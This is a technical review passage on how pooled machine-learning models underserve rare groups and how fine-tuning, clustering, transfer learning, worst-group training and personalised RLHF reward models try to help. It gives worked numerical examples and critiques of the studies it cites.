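The remedy adds two penalties to training. One pulls the distribution of inactive users' numbers toward that of active users, and the distribution of rare items' numbers toward that of popular items. The other spreads the numbers out so that users and items remain distinguishable. On three data sets, this reduced both biases and improved the recommendations somewhat.

The first penalty assumes that inactive users have much the same range of tastes as active ones. If some people rarely use a site because it offers little they like, pulling their numbers toward the majority could make their recommendations worse. Users with niche tastes can also be very active. A reader of obscure poetry may have rated hundreds of books that few other people have rated, which leaves the system with little data about each book.

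### How far to move from the pooled model

*Fine-tuning* continues training a pooled model on the records of one entity or type. It needs some of these records, but fewer than a local model would. Developers often stop after a few steps, or change only the last layer, to avoid fitting noise.

The two-slope example shows what stopping early does. The pooled slope is 1.9, while the true slopes are 2 for type A and 1 for type B. Suppose each entity has 20 records with a noise variance of 1, and its squared inputs average 1. A slope estimated from those records alone has an expected squared error of $1/20 = 0.05$. After $k$ steps of size $\eta$, fine-tuning gives

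$$b_k = \alpha\, b_{\text{pooled}} + (1-\alpha)\, b_{\text{local}}, \qquad \alpha = (1-2\eta)^k.$$

The table shows the expected excess error with $\eta = 0.1$.

| Steps | Weight of the pooled model | Error for A | Error for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.010 | 0.81 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.008 | 0.52 |
| 5 | 0.33 | 0.024 | 0.11 |
| 13 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0.047 |
| No limit | 0 | 0.050 | 0.050 |

If 90% of entities are of type A, five adaptation steps give the lowest average error. Entities of type B then have an error of 0.11, more than twice what they would have with models trained only on their own records. Type A needs little adaptation, so the number of steps that minimises average error is too small for type B. Choosing the number separately for each type would help, but this requires held-out records from type B.

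Developers can also train a local and a pooled model and average them directly. Grimberg, Hartley and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Model Averaging*, derive the best weight for the pooled estimate when the aim is to estimate a single mean:

$$\alpha^* = \frac{e_{\text{local}}}{e_{\text{local}} + e_{\text{pooled}}},$$

where each $e$ is the expected squared error for the entity in question. Some averaging always helps if the local estimate has any noise, but a weight above $2\alpha^*$ does more harm than good. Applied to the slopes, the formula gives a best weight of 0.83 for A and 0.06 for B. Anything above 0.12 is therefore harmful for B, including the 0.33 that results from five steps of fine-tuning.

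This is the shrinkage formula with the entity's own distance from the pooled estimate in place of the typical distance. The entity's own distance is unknown in practice, and Grimberg and colleagues say it is unclear whether any real method can match the ideal weight. The distance is hardest to estimate for entities with few records.

### Transfer between ethnic groups

Gao and Cui (2020), in *Deep transfer learning for reducing health care disparities*, compared three ways to train neural networks on cancer patients' molecular data. The networks predicted whether a patient would go a certain time without an event such as death or the cancer's return. Gao and Cui trained pooled networks on all patients and separate networks on each ethnic group. For transfer learning, they trained a network on European American patients and then adapted it to African American patients.

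The data came from The Cancer Genome Atlas, an American research collection. Combining different cancers, outcomes and time limits gave 224 prediction tasks, in which African Americans made up 6–25% of the patients. The table shows the mean AUC over all tasks.

| Training | European American | African American |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 0.73 | 0.67 |
| Separate | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Transfer | – | 0.69 |

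Transfer raised the African American score by 0.11 compared with separate training but by only 0.02 compared with pooling. Gao and Cui also report that transfer narrowed 125 of the 142 gaps larger than 0.05. This comparison favours transfer because they measured the original gap using the average of the pooled and separate results. Transfer could narrow the gap by beating that average, even if it did worse than the pooled network. The 224 tasks also reuse many of the same patients, so they provide less evidence than 224 independent tests would.

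In simulated data, pooled training produced a gap only when one group was small and the groups' data also differed, whereas with separate training a small group was enough. The pooled result fits the two-slope example, in which the shares matter only because the slopes differ.

It is harder to tell how much the groups differed in the real data. Gao and Cui fitted a logistic regression to each group and found a median correlation of only 0.04 between the two sets of coefficients. But some tasks had as few as ten African American patients and about 200 inputs. Coefficients estimated from so little data would hardly correlate even if the true relationships were the same in both groups.

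### Later tests of transfer

In *Optimizing clinico-genomic disease prediction across ancestries*, Gao and Cui (2024) repeated the comparison with genetic data on three diseases. The table shows the AUC of their neural networks. "Share" is the proportion of the data that comes from the smaller group.

| Disease and smaller group | Share | Europeans, pooled | Smaller group, pooled | Separate | Transfer |
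|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lung cancer, East Asian | 11% | 0.72 | 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Prostate cancer, African American | 6% | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| Alzheimer's, Latin American | 32% | 0.69 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.62 |
| Alzheimer's, African American | 23% | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.60 |

Transfer gave the smaller group its best results in all four cases, and Europeans were no worse off because they could keep their own model. It nearly closed the gap for prostate cancer, where the smaller group's share was the lowest of the four cases but its number of people was the highest (3,248). For Alzheimer's disease in African Americans, the AUC was still poor at 0.60.

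The same study found that transfer rarely helped when the model was a logistic regression. Gao and Cui attribute this to neural networks being better able to represent complicated relationships. Their own simulations give reason to doubt that explanation. Transfer still worked much better with neural networks in those simulations, even though disease risk depended on a simple weighted sum of genetic variants, which a logistic regression can represent well. The poor results may instead come from the particular way they adapted the logistic regression.

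In *Data Representation Bias and Conditional Distribution Shift Drive Predictive Performance Disparities*, Kumar and Cui (2026) used simulations to independently vary two causes of the gap in predictive performance between groups: the smaller group's share of the data, from 10% to 50%, and the correlation between the genetic effects in the two groups, from 0 to 1. With pooled training, the gap nearly disappeared when the shares were equal or the effects were identical. Differences in the frequency of genetic variants had little influence.

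Transfer generally beat both pooling and separate training for the smaller group. Its advantage over pooling was largest when the group was small and its genetic effects were very different from the larger group's. Its advantage over separate training was largest when the group was small and the effects were similar, because the larger group's data was then more useful. In the main experiments, however, even a 10% share meant 10,000 people, far more examples than most rare types have.

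Adapting a model to each person requires data from that person, but may not require data from many people of the same type. Thomsen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Racial disparities in continuous glucose monitoring-based 60-min glucose predictions*, tested this with 101 White and 104 Black Americans who had type 1 diabetes. They used an LSTM to predict each person's blood sugar an hour ahead from the previous hour's readings. For each participant, they trained models on 100 other people, varying the White share from 0% to 100% in steps of 10%. They then fine-tuned each model on the participant's own data, typically several weeks of readings, and tested it on the final week.

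Models trained only on one participant's data did worse than assuming that blood sugar would stay the same. Their typical error was 2.5–2.6 mmol/L, compared with about 2.0 for the pooled models. Replacing all the Black participants in the training data with White ones raised the error for Black participants by 0.04 mmol/L more than for White participants. After fine-tuning, that difference was 0.02 and no longer statistically significant.

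Fine-tuning may therefore have reduced the effect of the training mix, but the 95% interval for the effect after fine-tuning runs from −0.01 to 0.05, which still includes the original 0.04. The effect was already tiny, and age mattered far more. The error was 0.48 mmol/L higher for children than for adults before fine-tuning and 0.41 higher afterwards, even though children made up 40% of the participants. Their blood sugar may be harder to predict.

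### Step goals in MyHeart Counts

Yfantidou and colleagues fine-tuned a model for groups of users instead of individuals. MyHeart Counts had about 50,000 participants, of whom 4,920 shared step counts and other basic activity data. There were about five men for every woman. Measurement also differed between the sexes, since 46% of the men had at least one smartwatch record, compared with 28% of the women. Watches tend to count a healthy adult's daily steps more accurately than phones do.

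The researchers trained an LSTM to predict the next day's activity from 48 hourly step counts, as an app might do to set a personal goal. One version used only the step counts, while another also used eight user attributes: sex, ethnicity, age, body-mass index, heart condition, hypertension, joint problems and diabetes. For the personalised version, they froze all but the last layer of the network and fine-tuned that layer separately for the majority and minority group on each attribute.

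They compared the groups using disparate impact, here the ratio of how often the model predicted high activity for each group. When the model was given the attributes as inputs, disparities by sex, diabetes and joint problems remained, and the disparity by hypertension increased. Fine-tuning generally increased the disparities. The personalised models had larger disparities than at least one of the two pooled models for every attribute except race, which was borderline.

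Diabetes was the most extreme case. Users with diabetes were less active on average, and the layer fine-tuned on their records predicted low activity for all of them, including those who were very active. An app based on this model would never give a user with diabetes a high activity goal.

A fine-tuned model can predict the more common outcome every time without becoming less accurate overall. Suppose 30% of the days in a group's records are highly active, and earlier step counts only weakly predict which ones. Fine-tuning on that group may then put every day's chance of high activity below 50%. The model would then predict low activity every day and be right on 70% of days.

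Yfantidou and colleagues found that personalisation didn't significantly improve performance for either majority or minority groups. Their results do show wider differences in the goals people receive. But they measured these differences with disparate impact, which doesn't take true outcomes into account, so the results don't show wider gaps in error. The low goals for active users with diabetes are clearly mistakes, though the researchers didn't measure how common such mistakes were.

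Fine-tuning on each person's records, as Thomsen and colleagues did, might avoid this problem. An active person's own step counts would raise the predictions for that person, whereas in a group layer the records of less active people with the same illness outnumber them.

### A starting point that adapts quickly

Fine-tuning usually begins from a model trained to predict well as it stands. *Meta-learning* instead trains a starting point that will predict well after a little fine-tuning. Ghosh and colleagues describe the best-known version, model-agnostic meta-learning (MAML), which splits each entity's records into two parts. The method adapts the shared parameters $\theta$ to the first part and measures the error on the second:

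$$\min_\theta \sum_i L\big(D_i^{\text{val}};\, \theta_i\big), \qquad \theta_i = \theta - \eta \nabla L\big(D_i^{\text{train}};\, \theta\big).$$

The training data should therefore include several entities of the rare type, each with enough records to split. A new entity then needs only a few records of its own.

The sum runs over entities, so a hospital with many records doesn't automatically dominate, but a type with many hospitals does. In the two-slope example, one step of fine-tuning reduces every entity's distance from its own slope by the same factor, so if 90% of the entities are of type A, the best starting slope is 1.9, as in the pooled model. With $\eta = 0.25$, each step halves the distance. Without noise, entities of type A start within 0.1 of their slope, while those of type B need four steps to get that close.

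Meta-learning is better able to find a starting point from which small changes have large effects on the rare type when the network has many parameters. But training still does little to favour such a starting point if few of the training entities are of that type. Ghosh and colleagues warn that a single starting point may be hard to adapt when entities fall into very different groups, such as patients from different countries.

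One solution is to make the starting point depend on the entity's traits, or on an estimate of them from its first few records. According to the survey, Chen and colleagues did this in 2022 to predict water quality and quantity in varied river basins. A rare type can then have its own starting point, but the model has to learn it from the few entities of that type. Ghosh and colleagues add that nobody has yet established how diverse the entities must be to make this worthwhile.

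### Clustering entities

Another compromise between a single pooled model and a separate model for each entity is to sort entities into clusters and train one model per cluster. *Three Approaches for Personalization with Applications to Federated Learning* (Mansour, Mohri and colleagues, 2020) uses the example of a phone keyboard that suggests the next word. After "I live in the state of", a pooled model would suggest the same state to everyone. But a model trained only on one user's data isn't feasible, because the model is extremely complex and a user may supply only a few hundred examples.

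Their method trains $q$ models at once and assigns each user to the one that works best:

$$\min_{h_1,\dots,h_q} \sum_k \lambda_k \min_{i} L_k(h_i).$$

Here $L_k(h_i)$ is the error of model $h_i$ on user $k$'s records, and $\lambda_k$ is that user's weight. In each round, each phone in a sample selects the model with the lowest error on its own records. Training then updates each model using the phones that selected it. The records stay on the phones, as in other federated learning.

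Clustering methods use their clusters wherever they reduce the average error most, so a rare type may not get its own model. Suppose the common type has two variants, with slopes of 2.2 and 1.8, each supplying 49% of the records. A rare type with a slope of 1 supplies the other 2%. As before, inputs have variance 1 and there is no noise.

| Two clusters | Average error | Error for the rare type |
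|---|---|---|
| Both common variants together, rare type alone | 0.039 | 0 |
| One common variant alone, the other with the rare type | 0.012 | 0.59 |

The second arrangement has the lower average error, so the method splits the common type and leaves the rare one in a cluster that doesn't suit it. A third cluster would solve the problem here, but the rare type's model would then train on only 2% of the records.

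Mansour and colleagues show that clustering generalises well if the average cluster has enough records for the complexity of its model. The guarantee doesn't depend on the user with the fewest records because it, too, is an average weighted by record counts. With a million records and ten clusters, the average cluster has 100,000 records, but the cluster for a rare type might have 2,000. They suggest trying several numbers of clusters and letting each user keep whichever model does best on that user's held-out records, which again requires each user to have some records to spare.

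The paper also proposes training on a weighted mixture of one user's data and everyone else's, much as Cerqueira and colleagues oversampled one time series. This can give a rare user's data more weight without assigning the user to a cluster, but it requires a separate model for each user.

*Ensembles of Localised Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Godahewa, Bandara and colleagues, 2020) addresses the risk of putting a series in the wrong cluster. The researchers cluster the series repeatedly, changing the number of clusters or the random starting point, and average the forecasts from all the resulting models, so one bad assignment affects only part of the forecast. In tests on eight data sets, these ensembles were significantly more accurate than ordinary pooled models and local ones.

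Better accuracy doesn't prove that the clusters correspond to real types. Montero-Manso and Hyndman found that even random clusters can improve forecasts, because several models can represent more complicated patterns than one. Averaging across clusterings has a drawback for a rare series. If only one of ten clusterings separates it from the common ones, nine tenths of its forecast still comes from models fitted mostly to other kinds of series.

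### Checking that every group gains

Personalisation can lower the average error while raising it for some groups. Suriyakumar and colleagues propose two conditions for detecting this, taken from earlier work by Ustun and colleagues. Let $R_g(h)$ be the error of model $h$ on group $g$, let $h_0$ be a model trained without group membership, and let $h_g$ be the personalised model when a person reports belonging to $g$. Then

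$$R_g(h_g) \le R_g(h_0) \qquad \text{and} \qquad R_g(h_g) \le R_g(h_{g'}) \;\text{ for every other group } g'.$$

The first condition, *rationality*, means that a group does at least as well by reporting its membership as by using the model that ignores membership. The second, *envy-freeness*, means that the group would not get better predictions by claiming to be a different group. If either condition fails, a patient who wants an accurate prediction has a reason to withhold information or lie.

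In one real example, a logistic regression screened 1,152 people for sleep apnoea. The table shows how its training error changed when the researchers added age and sex.

| Group | People | Without age and sex | With age and sex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women under 30 | 48 | 38.1% | 26.8% |
| Men under 30 | 49 | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| Women 30 to 60 | 304 | 30.3% | 29.1% |
| Men 30 to 60 | 447 | 15.4% | 15.2% |
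| Women over 60 | 123 | 19.3% | 21.9% |
| Men over 60 | 181 | 11.0% | 8.2% |
| Everyone | 1,152 | 20.4% | 19.4% |

Overall error fell by one percentage point, but error rose for young men and older women. It fell most for young women, the smallest group, so personalisation doesn't always favour the common types.

Choosing between models by their average error can also leave a group with nothing. In another invented example, a personalised model can use only one of two diagnostic tests. Test 1 reduces group B's errors from 20 to 5 and leaves group A's at 20, while test 2 reduces A's from 20 to 10 and leaves B's at 20. Test 1 gives fewer errors in total, so A's members report their group for no benefit. (The paper's text names A as the group that gains, but its table shows that it is B.)

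The researchers then tried three kinds of model and three ways of using group membership on six clinical data sets. With the most common combination, a logistic regression with separate terms for each attribute, at least one group significantly failed a condition in four of the six data sets when measured by error, and in five when measured by AUC or calibration. No method avoided the problem in every case. In one data set, training a separate model for each group lowered the overall error by 0.4 points but raised one group's error by 23.3.

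The check requires training only one extra model, but it needs enough test data from every group. Its statistical test counts a group as benefiting unless held-out data show otherwise (the paper prints the test's inequalities the wrong way round). A rare group can therefore pass because it is too small to reveal any harm. If a fifth of the sleep apnoea data were held out, the test set would include about ten men under 30, and a single prediction would change their error rate by about ten percentage points. Developers could instead require evidence of a gain before asking for sensitive information, as Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend for race.

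If a group fails the check, developers can use a different model for it. The researchers tried this with a model that predicted deaths among 2,066 patients with acute kidney injury. Adding sex and race as inputs lowered the overall error by 1.4 points but raised it by 2.7 for Black men and 1.9 for men classified as "other". Returning those two groups to the model without sex and race undid the increases and left everyone else's predictions unchanged.

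Choosing the best of several models for each group offered larger gains. For Black women, the personalised model had an error rate of 55.5%, and a model trained only on Black women had an error rate 33.1 percentage points lower. This gain is probably overstated, because the test set had only about 413 patients in all and the researchers appear to have used it both to choose and to evaluate the models. The result still suggests that predictions for a small group can sometimes be more accurate without the pooled data, even when separate models do badly for other small groups.

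## Reward models trained on pooled human ratings

Companies that train chatbots ask raters to compare pairs of answers, then train a *reward model* on the pooled comparisons to predict which answer people prefer. Here the entities are the raters, and an entity type is a set of raters with similar preferences, such as those who like short answers.

### From choices to scores

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, describe the usual procedure, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers fine-tune a language model on good examples and have it write two answers to each prompt. Raters pick the one they prefer. The reward model gives every answer a score $r$, and the Bradley–Terry formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

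$$P(X \text{ preferred to } Y) = \frac{e^{r_X}}{e^{r_X} + e^{r_Y}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_X - r_Y)}}.$$

Training finds the scores that make the raters' actual choices most probable. The developers then train the language model $\pi$ to write answers with high scores:

$$\max_\pi \; E_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The second term is a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and $\beta$ sets its strength.

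Suppose 90% of raters always prefer answer X and 10% always prefer Y. The pooled model fits best when it predicts X with a probability of 0.9, which puts X's score above Y's by $\ln(0.9/0.1) = \ln 9 \approx 2.2$. It then predicts the majority's choices correctly and the minority's wrongly. Because the model ignores who made each choice, it would learn the same scores if every rater picked X 90% of the time.

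The last stage of training can increase the majority's advantage. If the starting model gives X and Y equally often, the best trained model gives X $e^{(r_X - r_Y)/\beta}$ times as often as Y. The table shows how often the trained model gives X.

| $\beta$ | 90% of raters prefer X | 55% of raters prefer X |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 60% |
| 0.1 | over 99.99% | 88% |

With a weak penalty, nearly everyone gets X, even if only a narrow majority prefers it. *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025) likens a single score to one imaginary user with the population's average preferences. It also shows that a predictor that ignores the rater's identity can be right at most as often as the majority's share, which here is 90% or 55%.

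### Unrepresentative raters and real disagreement

If 60% of a chatbot's users prefer answer Y to answer X, but only 10% of its raters do, the pooled score favours X, the wrong answer for most users. Recruiting raters who better represent the users, or reweighting the existing raters to match them, would put Y ahead by $\ln(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.4$. But one score still can't satisfy both groups, so the 40% of users who prefer X would then get the wrong answer.

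Some evidence suggests that the ratings are unrepresentative. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *When Personalization Meets Reality*, cite earlier findings that RLHF favours the views of Western, highly educated people, although most users live outside the United States. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) found that reward models consistently match the opinions of some social groups better than those of others. The raters may not be the cause, because a reward model usually starts from a language model that may already favour some opinions. *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs in Safety* (2025) comes closer to testing the raters' effect. It varies who gives the ratings and reports that the trained model changes.

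Even with representative raters, pooled choices can fail to show how strongly people prefer one option over another. Suppose X is worth 1 unit more than Y to each person in a 90% majority, and 20 units less to everyone else. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the majority picks X 73% of the time and the minority almost never does. X therefore wins 66% of all comparisons and gets the higher score, although Y is better by 1.1 units on average. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures this kind of loss as the ratio of the best achievable average benefit to the average benefit the trained model delivers.

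### A limit on single scores

Chakraborty and colleagues prove that a single reward must misrepresent groups that disagree. With unlimited data, the pooled model learns the average of the groups' preferences weighted by their shares of the ratings, $p^* = \sum_u \eta_u p_u$, where $\eta_u$ is group $u$'s share. If two groups' preferences are a distance $d$ apart, $p^*$ is $(1-\eta_u)\,d$ from group $u$'s preferences. In the example, this distance is 0.9 for the minority and 0.1 for the majority, as in the two-slope model.

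They assume that the score is a linear function of the answer's features, whose size is at most $D$. The pooled parameters $\phi^*$ then differ from the group's own parameters $\phi_u$ by at least

$$\|\phi^* - \phi_u\| \ge \frac{\varepsilon\,(1 - \eta_u)}{4D}.$$

With two groups, $\varepsilon$ equals $d$. With more, it measures how much further group $u$ is from some other group than any third group is. The result applies only to groups for which $\varepsilon$ is positive.

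A second theorem gives a lower bound on how much worse the pooled language model is for a group than a model trained on that group's own reward. The bound is proportional to $\varepsilon(1-\eta_u)/\beta^2$. The proof starts from the square of the difference in scores, so $\varepsilon(1-\eta_u)$ should probably be squared too, which would make the bound much smaller for groups that differ only slightly.

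Chakraborty and colleagues call this an impossibility result, but it compares the pooled model with a separate model tailored to each group. Any model that gives everyone the same answers, including the one the researchers propose as a remedy, will fall short of that standard for some group if the groups want different things.

To test the effect of share, they trained reward models on choices that GPT-4 made while playing two groups of raters.

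| Majority : minority | Accuracy for majority | Accuracy for minority | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 66.8% | 70.4% | 68.6% |
| 2:1 | 72.8% | 48.8% | 60.8% |
| 6:1 | 72.4% | 45.2% | 58.8% |
| 10:1 | 71.6% | 42.0% | 56.8% |

Most of the minority's loss has already occurred at a ratio of 2:1, when the minority still supplies a third of the data. Weighted by its 10:1 mix, the last row averages 68.9%, about the same as the first row. A developer who tested the model on the same mix of raters would therefore see no decline.

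### Several rewards and the worst-off group

The remedy in *MaxMin-RLHF* begins by learning a reward model for each group. If nobody has recorded the groups, the method clusters the raters by their choices, much as Mansour and colleagues clustered phone users, and trains one reward model per cluster. It then trains one language model for whichever group currently has the lowest expected reward:

$$\max_\pi \min_u \; E_{y \sim \pi}[r_u(y)] - \beta\, \text{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

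Finding the worst-off group requires comparing rewards between groups, which the Bradley–Terry formula doesn't support. Adding 5 to all of one group's rewards leaves that group's predicted choices unchanged but can change which group looks worst off.

In a small test with film reviews, 80% of the simulated raters wanted positive reviews and 20% wanted short ones. Training with a single reward produced positive but wordy reviews, while the max-min method produced reviews that were both positive and short. A good compromise existed because the two preferences are compatible, but there might not be one when groups want conflicting things.

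In a larger test, GPT-4 compared each trained model's answers with the original model's on 50 prompts. For one simulated group, the max-min model won 60% of comparisons. A single-reward model won 52% when trained on groups of equal size and 45% when that group was outnumbered 10 to 1. The max-min rewards appear to have been learned from equal groups, so 52% is the fairer figure to compare with 60%. On the other two data sets, the corresponding gains were 2 and 3 points. With 50 prompts, chance could explain all three gains.

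In *SharedRep-RLHF*, Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2025) tested the method with smaller minorities and found that it needed a minority share of about 20% to approach parity. A separate reward for a rare group relies on that group's few ratings, so they instead write each group's parameters as $\theta_u = B w_u$, where the shared traits $B$ are estimated from all raters and each group has its own weights $w_u$. On film reviews with a 1% minority, this raised the minority's average score from 0.59 to 0.69, compared with 0.81 for a model trained on the true rewards.

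On school mathematics problems, sharing helped when the minority supplied 10% of the data or less, but separate rewards did better at 15% and 20%. The paper's theory bounds each group's error in terms of the total number of ratings, which is too optimistic because the model could not learn $w_u$ for a group with no ratings.

### Telling the model who is asking

Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, apply worst-group training without a separate reward model. An answer's implied score is $\beta$ times the logarithm of how much more probable the language model makes it than the starting model did. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, the objective is

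$$\min_\pi \max_g E_g\!\left[-\log \sigma\!\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_w \mid x_g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x_g)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_l \mid x_g)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x_g)}\right)\right],$$

where $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$. The prompt $x_g$ includes the person's group, so the model can give X to one group and Y to another. That avoids the conflict in the opening example, but only if the model knows each user's group.

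Ramesh and colleagues tested worst-group training on survey answers from Nigeria, Egypt, India, China and Japan, using Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google. It improved both loss and accuracy for the worst-served country. If the country numbers follow the order of the paper's list, the two worst-served were Egypt and Japan. Japan had the most data of the five, so scarcity doesn't explain its poor results. Ramesh and colleagues attribute them to the original language model. They acknowledge the usual drop in average performance, and add that the method offers little advantage when groups are equally large and equally hard to predict.

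### Inferring a type from a few choices

A chatbot can also estimate a user's type from a handful of comparisons. Poddar, Wan and colleagues (2024), in *Personalizing Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Variational Preference Learning*, train an encoder that turns a person's choices $C$ into a probability distribution $q(z \mid C)$ over a list of numbers $z$. The reward model then scores each answer using $z$. Training maximises

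$$E_{z \sim q}\big[\log P(\text{choice} \mid z)\big] - \lambda\, \text{KL}\big(q(z \mid C) \,\|\, p(z)\big),$$

where $p(z)$ is a fixed distribution, the same for everyone, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. A new user would answer two to eight questions, and nobody has to label the types.

A reward model with an encoder reached 76.4% accuracy on two simulated types of rater, one favouring helpful answers and the other honest ones, compared with 47.2% for a pooled model. The researchers had removed the comparisons on which the types agreed, so a pooled model could hardly score above 50%. The result shows that the encoder can separate the types, but it overstates the likely benefit in ordinary use.

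The method can also fail without any obvious sign. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Swap-guided Preference Learning for Personalized Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that $z$ sometimes becomes the same for every user. The penalty is then zero, and the reward model predicts choices from the text of the answers alone. With four simulated user types, variational preference learning was 57.1% accurate and the pooled model 57.4%. Kim and Kim raised accuracy to 62.2% by pairing each user with an invented one who makes the opposite choices, and training the encoder to give the two opposite values of $z$.

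*Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) presents another method that shares information between users. With fewer than ten answers from a new user, the method's AUC was 10–15% higher than a pooled model's, while a separate model for each user did poorly. Dong and colleagues, by contrast, found that separate models were a strong baseline, probably because their data sets had only five to eight users with thousands of choices each.

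### Accuracy for minority raters

*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent gaps. One of its two data sets, DSP, has 500 simulated users, who each prefer one of five styles of answer. Three of the styles are each preferred by only 5% of users, and these groups count as minorities. In the other data set, Personal-LLM, the minority is the 15% of users whose choices agree least with those of the rest. The table shows the percentage of choices that each method predicted correctly.

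| Method | DSP, minority | DSP, majority | Personal-LLM, minority | Personal-LLM, majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 31.5 | 78.8 | 56.7 | 87.9 |
| Variational preference learning | 30.9 | 77.2 | 50.3 | 86.7 |
| Learned numbers for each user | 69.7 | 78.4 | 70.3 | 89.3 |
| Learned numbers plus reweighting | 72.7 | 76.4 | 73.3 | 90.1 |
| PAFO | 74.5 | 78.7 | 75.0 | 91.1 |

For minority users in DSP, the pooled model did worse than chance. Learning a list of numbers for each known user closed most of the gap, and reweighting added three points. PAFO fine-tunes a specialist model for each minority, then trains a single model to reproduce each specialist's scores for that specialist's group. PAFO's advantage over reweighting is small. For the Personal-LLM minority, which has 15 users with 20 test choices each, the difference is 1.7 points, or five of 300 choices.

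Real raters seem to disagree less than simulated ones. Dong and colleagues examined a set of human judgements of summaries in which each of the five most active raters agreed with the majority 81–87% of the time. In one synthetic set, at least one user disagreed on almost every comparison. *P-GenRM* (2026) tested a personalised reward model on PRISM, a collection of real people's ratings of chatbots, in which a few types of user are common and many are rare. Accuracy was 65.2% averaged over types and 65.3% averaged over records, so the model was about as accurate for rare types as for common ones on average. However, the method created those types by clustering, and if the clusters mix people who really disagree, the averages could hide a gap in accuracy between them.

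### Hidden types and harmful preferences

Methods that protect groups only work if people can be sorted into groups. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) argues that people's preferences may not form stable groups, and that group membership can be ambiguous or proprietary. It favours using several reward functions at once. A single type may also describe a person badly, for example someone who wants brief answers about cooking and detailed ones about medicine.

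A few answers may not reveal that a user belongs to a rare type, even when the types are distinct. Suppose 5% of users belong to the minority, and each user gives their type's typical answer 80% of the time. Each minority answer multiplies the odds of belonging to the minority by 4, and each majority answer divides them by 4. The odds start at 1 to 19, so minority answers must outnumber majority answers by at least three before the minority type becomes the better guess. Three questions would correctly identify only 51% of minority users, and eight would identify about 80%. Questions that both types usually answer the same way provide no information about a user's type. In simulated robot tasks, Poddar and colleagues needed only half as many questions when they chose the most informative ones.

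Some minority preferences should not be served. If 10% of raters prefer a false medical answer, predicting their choices more accurately doesn't make the answer good for them. Other raters may want abusive content or help with a crime. Zhao and colleagues warn that personalised reward models may learn and preserve harmful preferences more effectively than pooled ones. Max-min training is especially vulnerable to this problem, because a group with extreme demands can easily have the lowest reward and so determine how the model responds to everyone.

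Personalisation can weaken safety even without malicious raters. Dong and colleagues found that it lowered scores on safety and reasoning benchmarks by up to 20%. Developers can limit the damage by personalising tone, length and detail while applying the same safety and accuracy rules to everyone. They would still have to decide which disagreements are matters of taste, because they can't determine that from the ratings alone.
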